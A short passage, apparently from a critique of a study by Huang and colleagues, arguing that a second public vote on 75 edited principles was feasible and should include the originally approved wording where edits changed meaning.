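Huang and colleagues could have done this with a second vote on the 75 edited principles. With about 400 votes on each, they could have estimated its support to within five percentage points. At 34 votes per person, the average in the first round, that would have taken about 880 people, fewer than had already taken part. But if people could only accept or reject a single text, its drafters could still choose the version they preferred among those voters would accept. Where an edit had changed the meaning, as with the principle on sexual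 harassment, the ballot should also include the wording people had originally approved.
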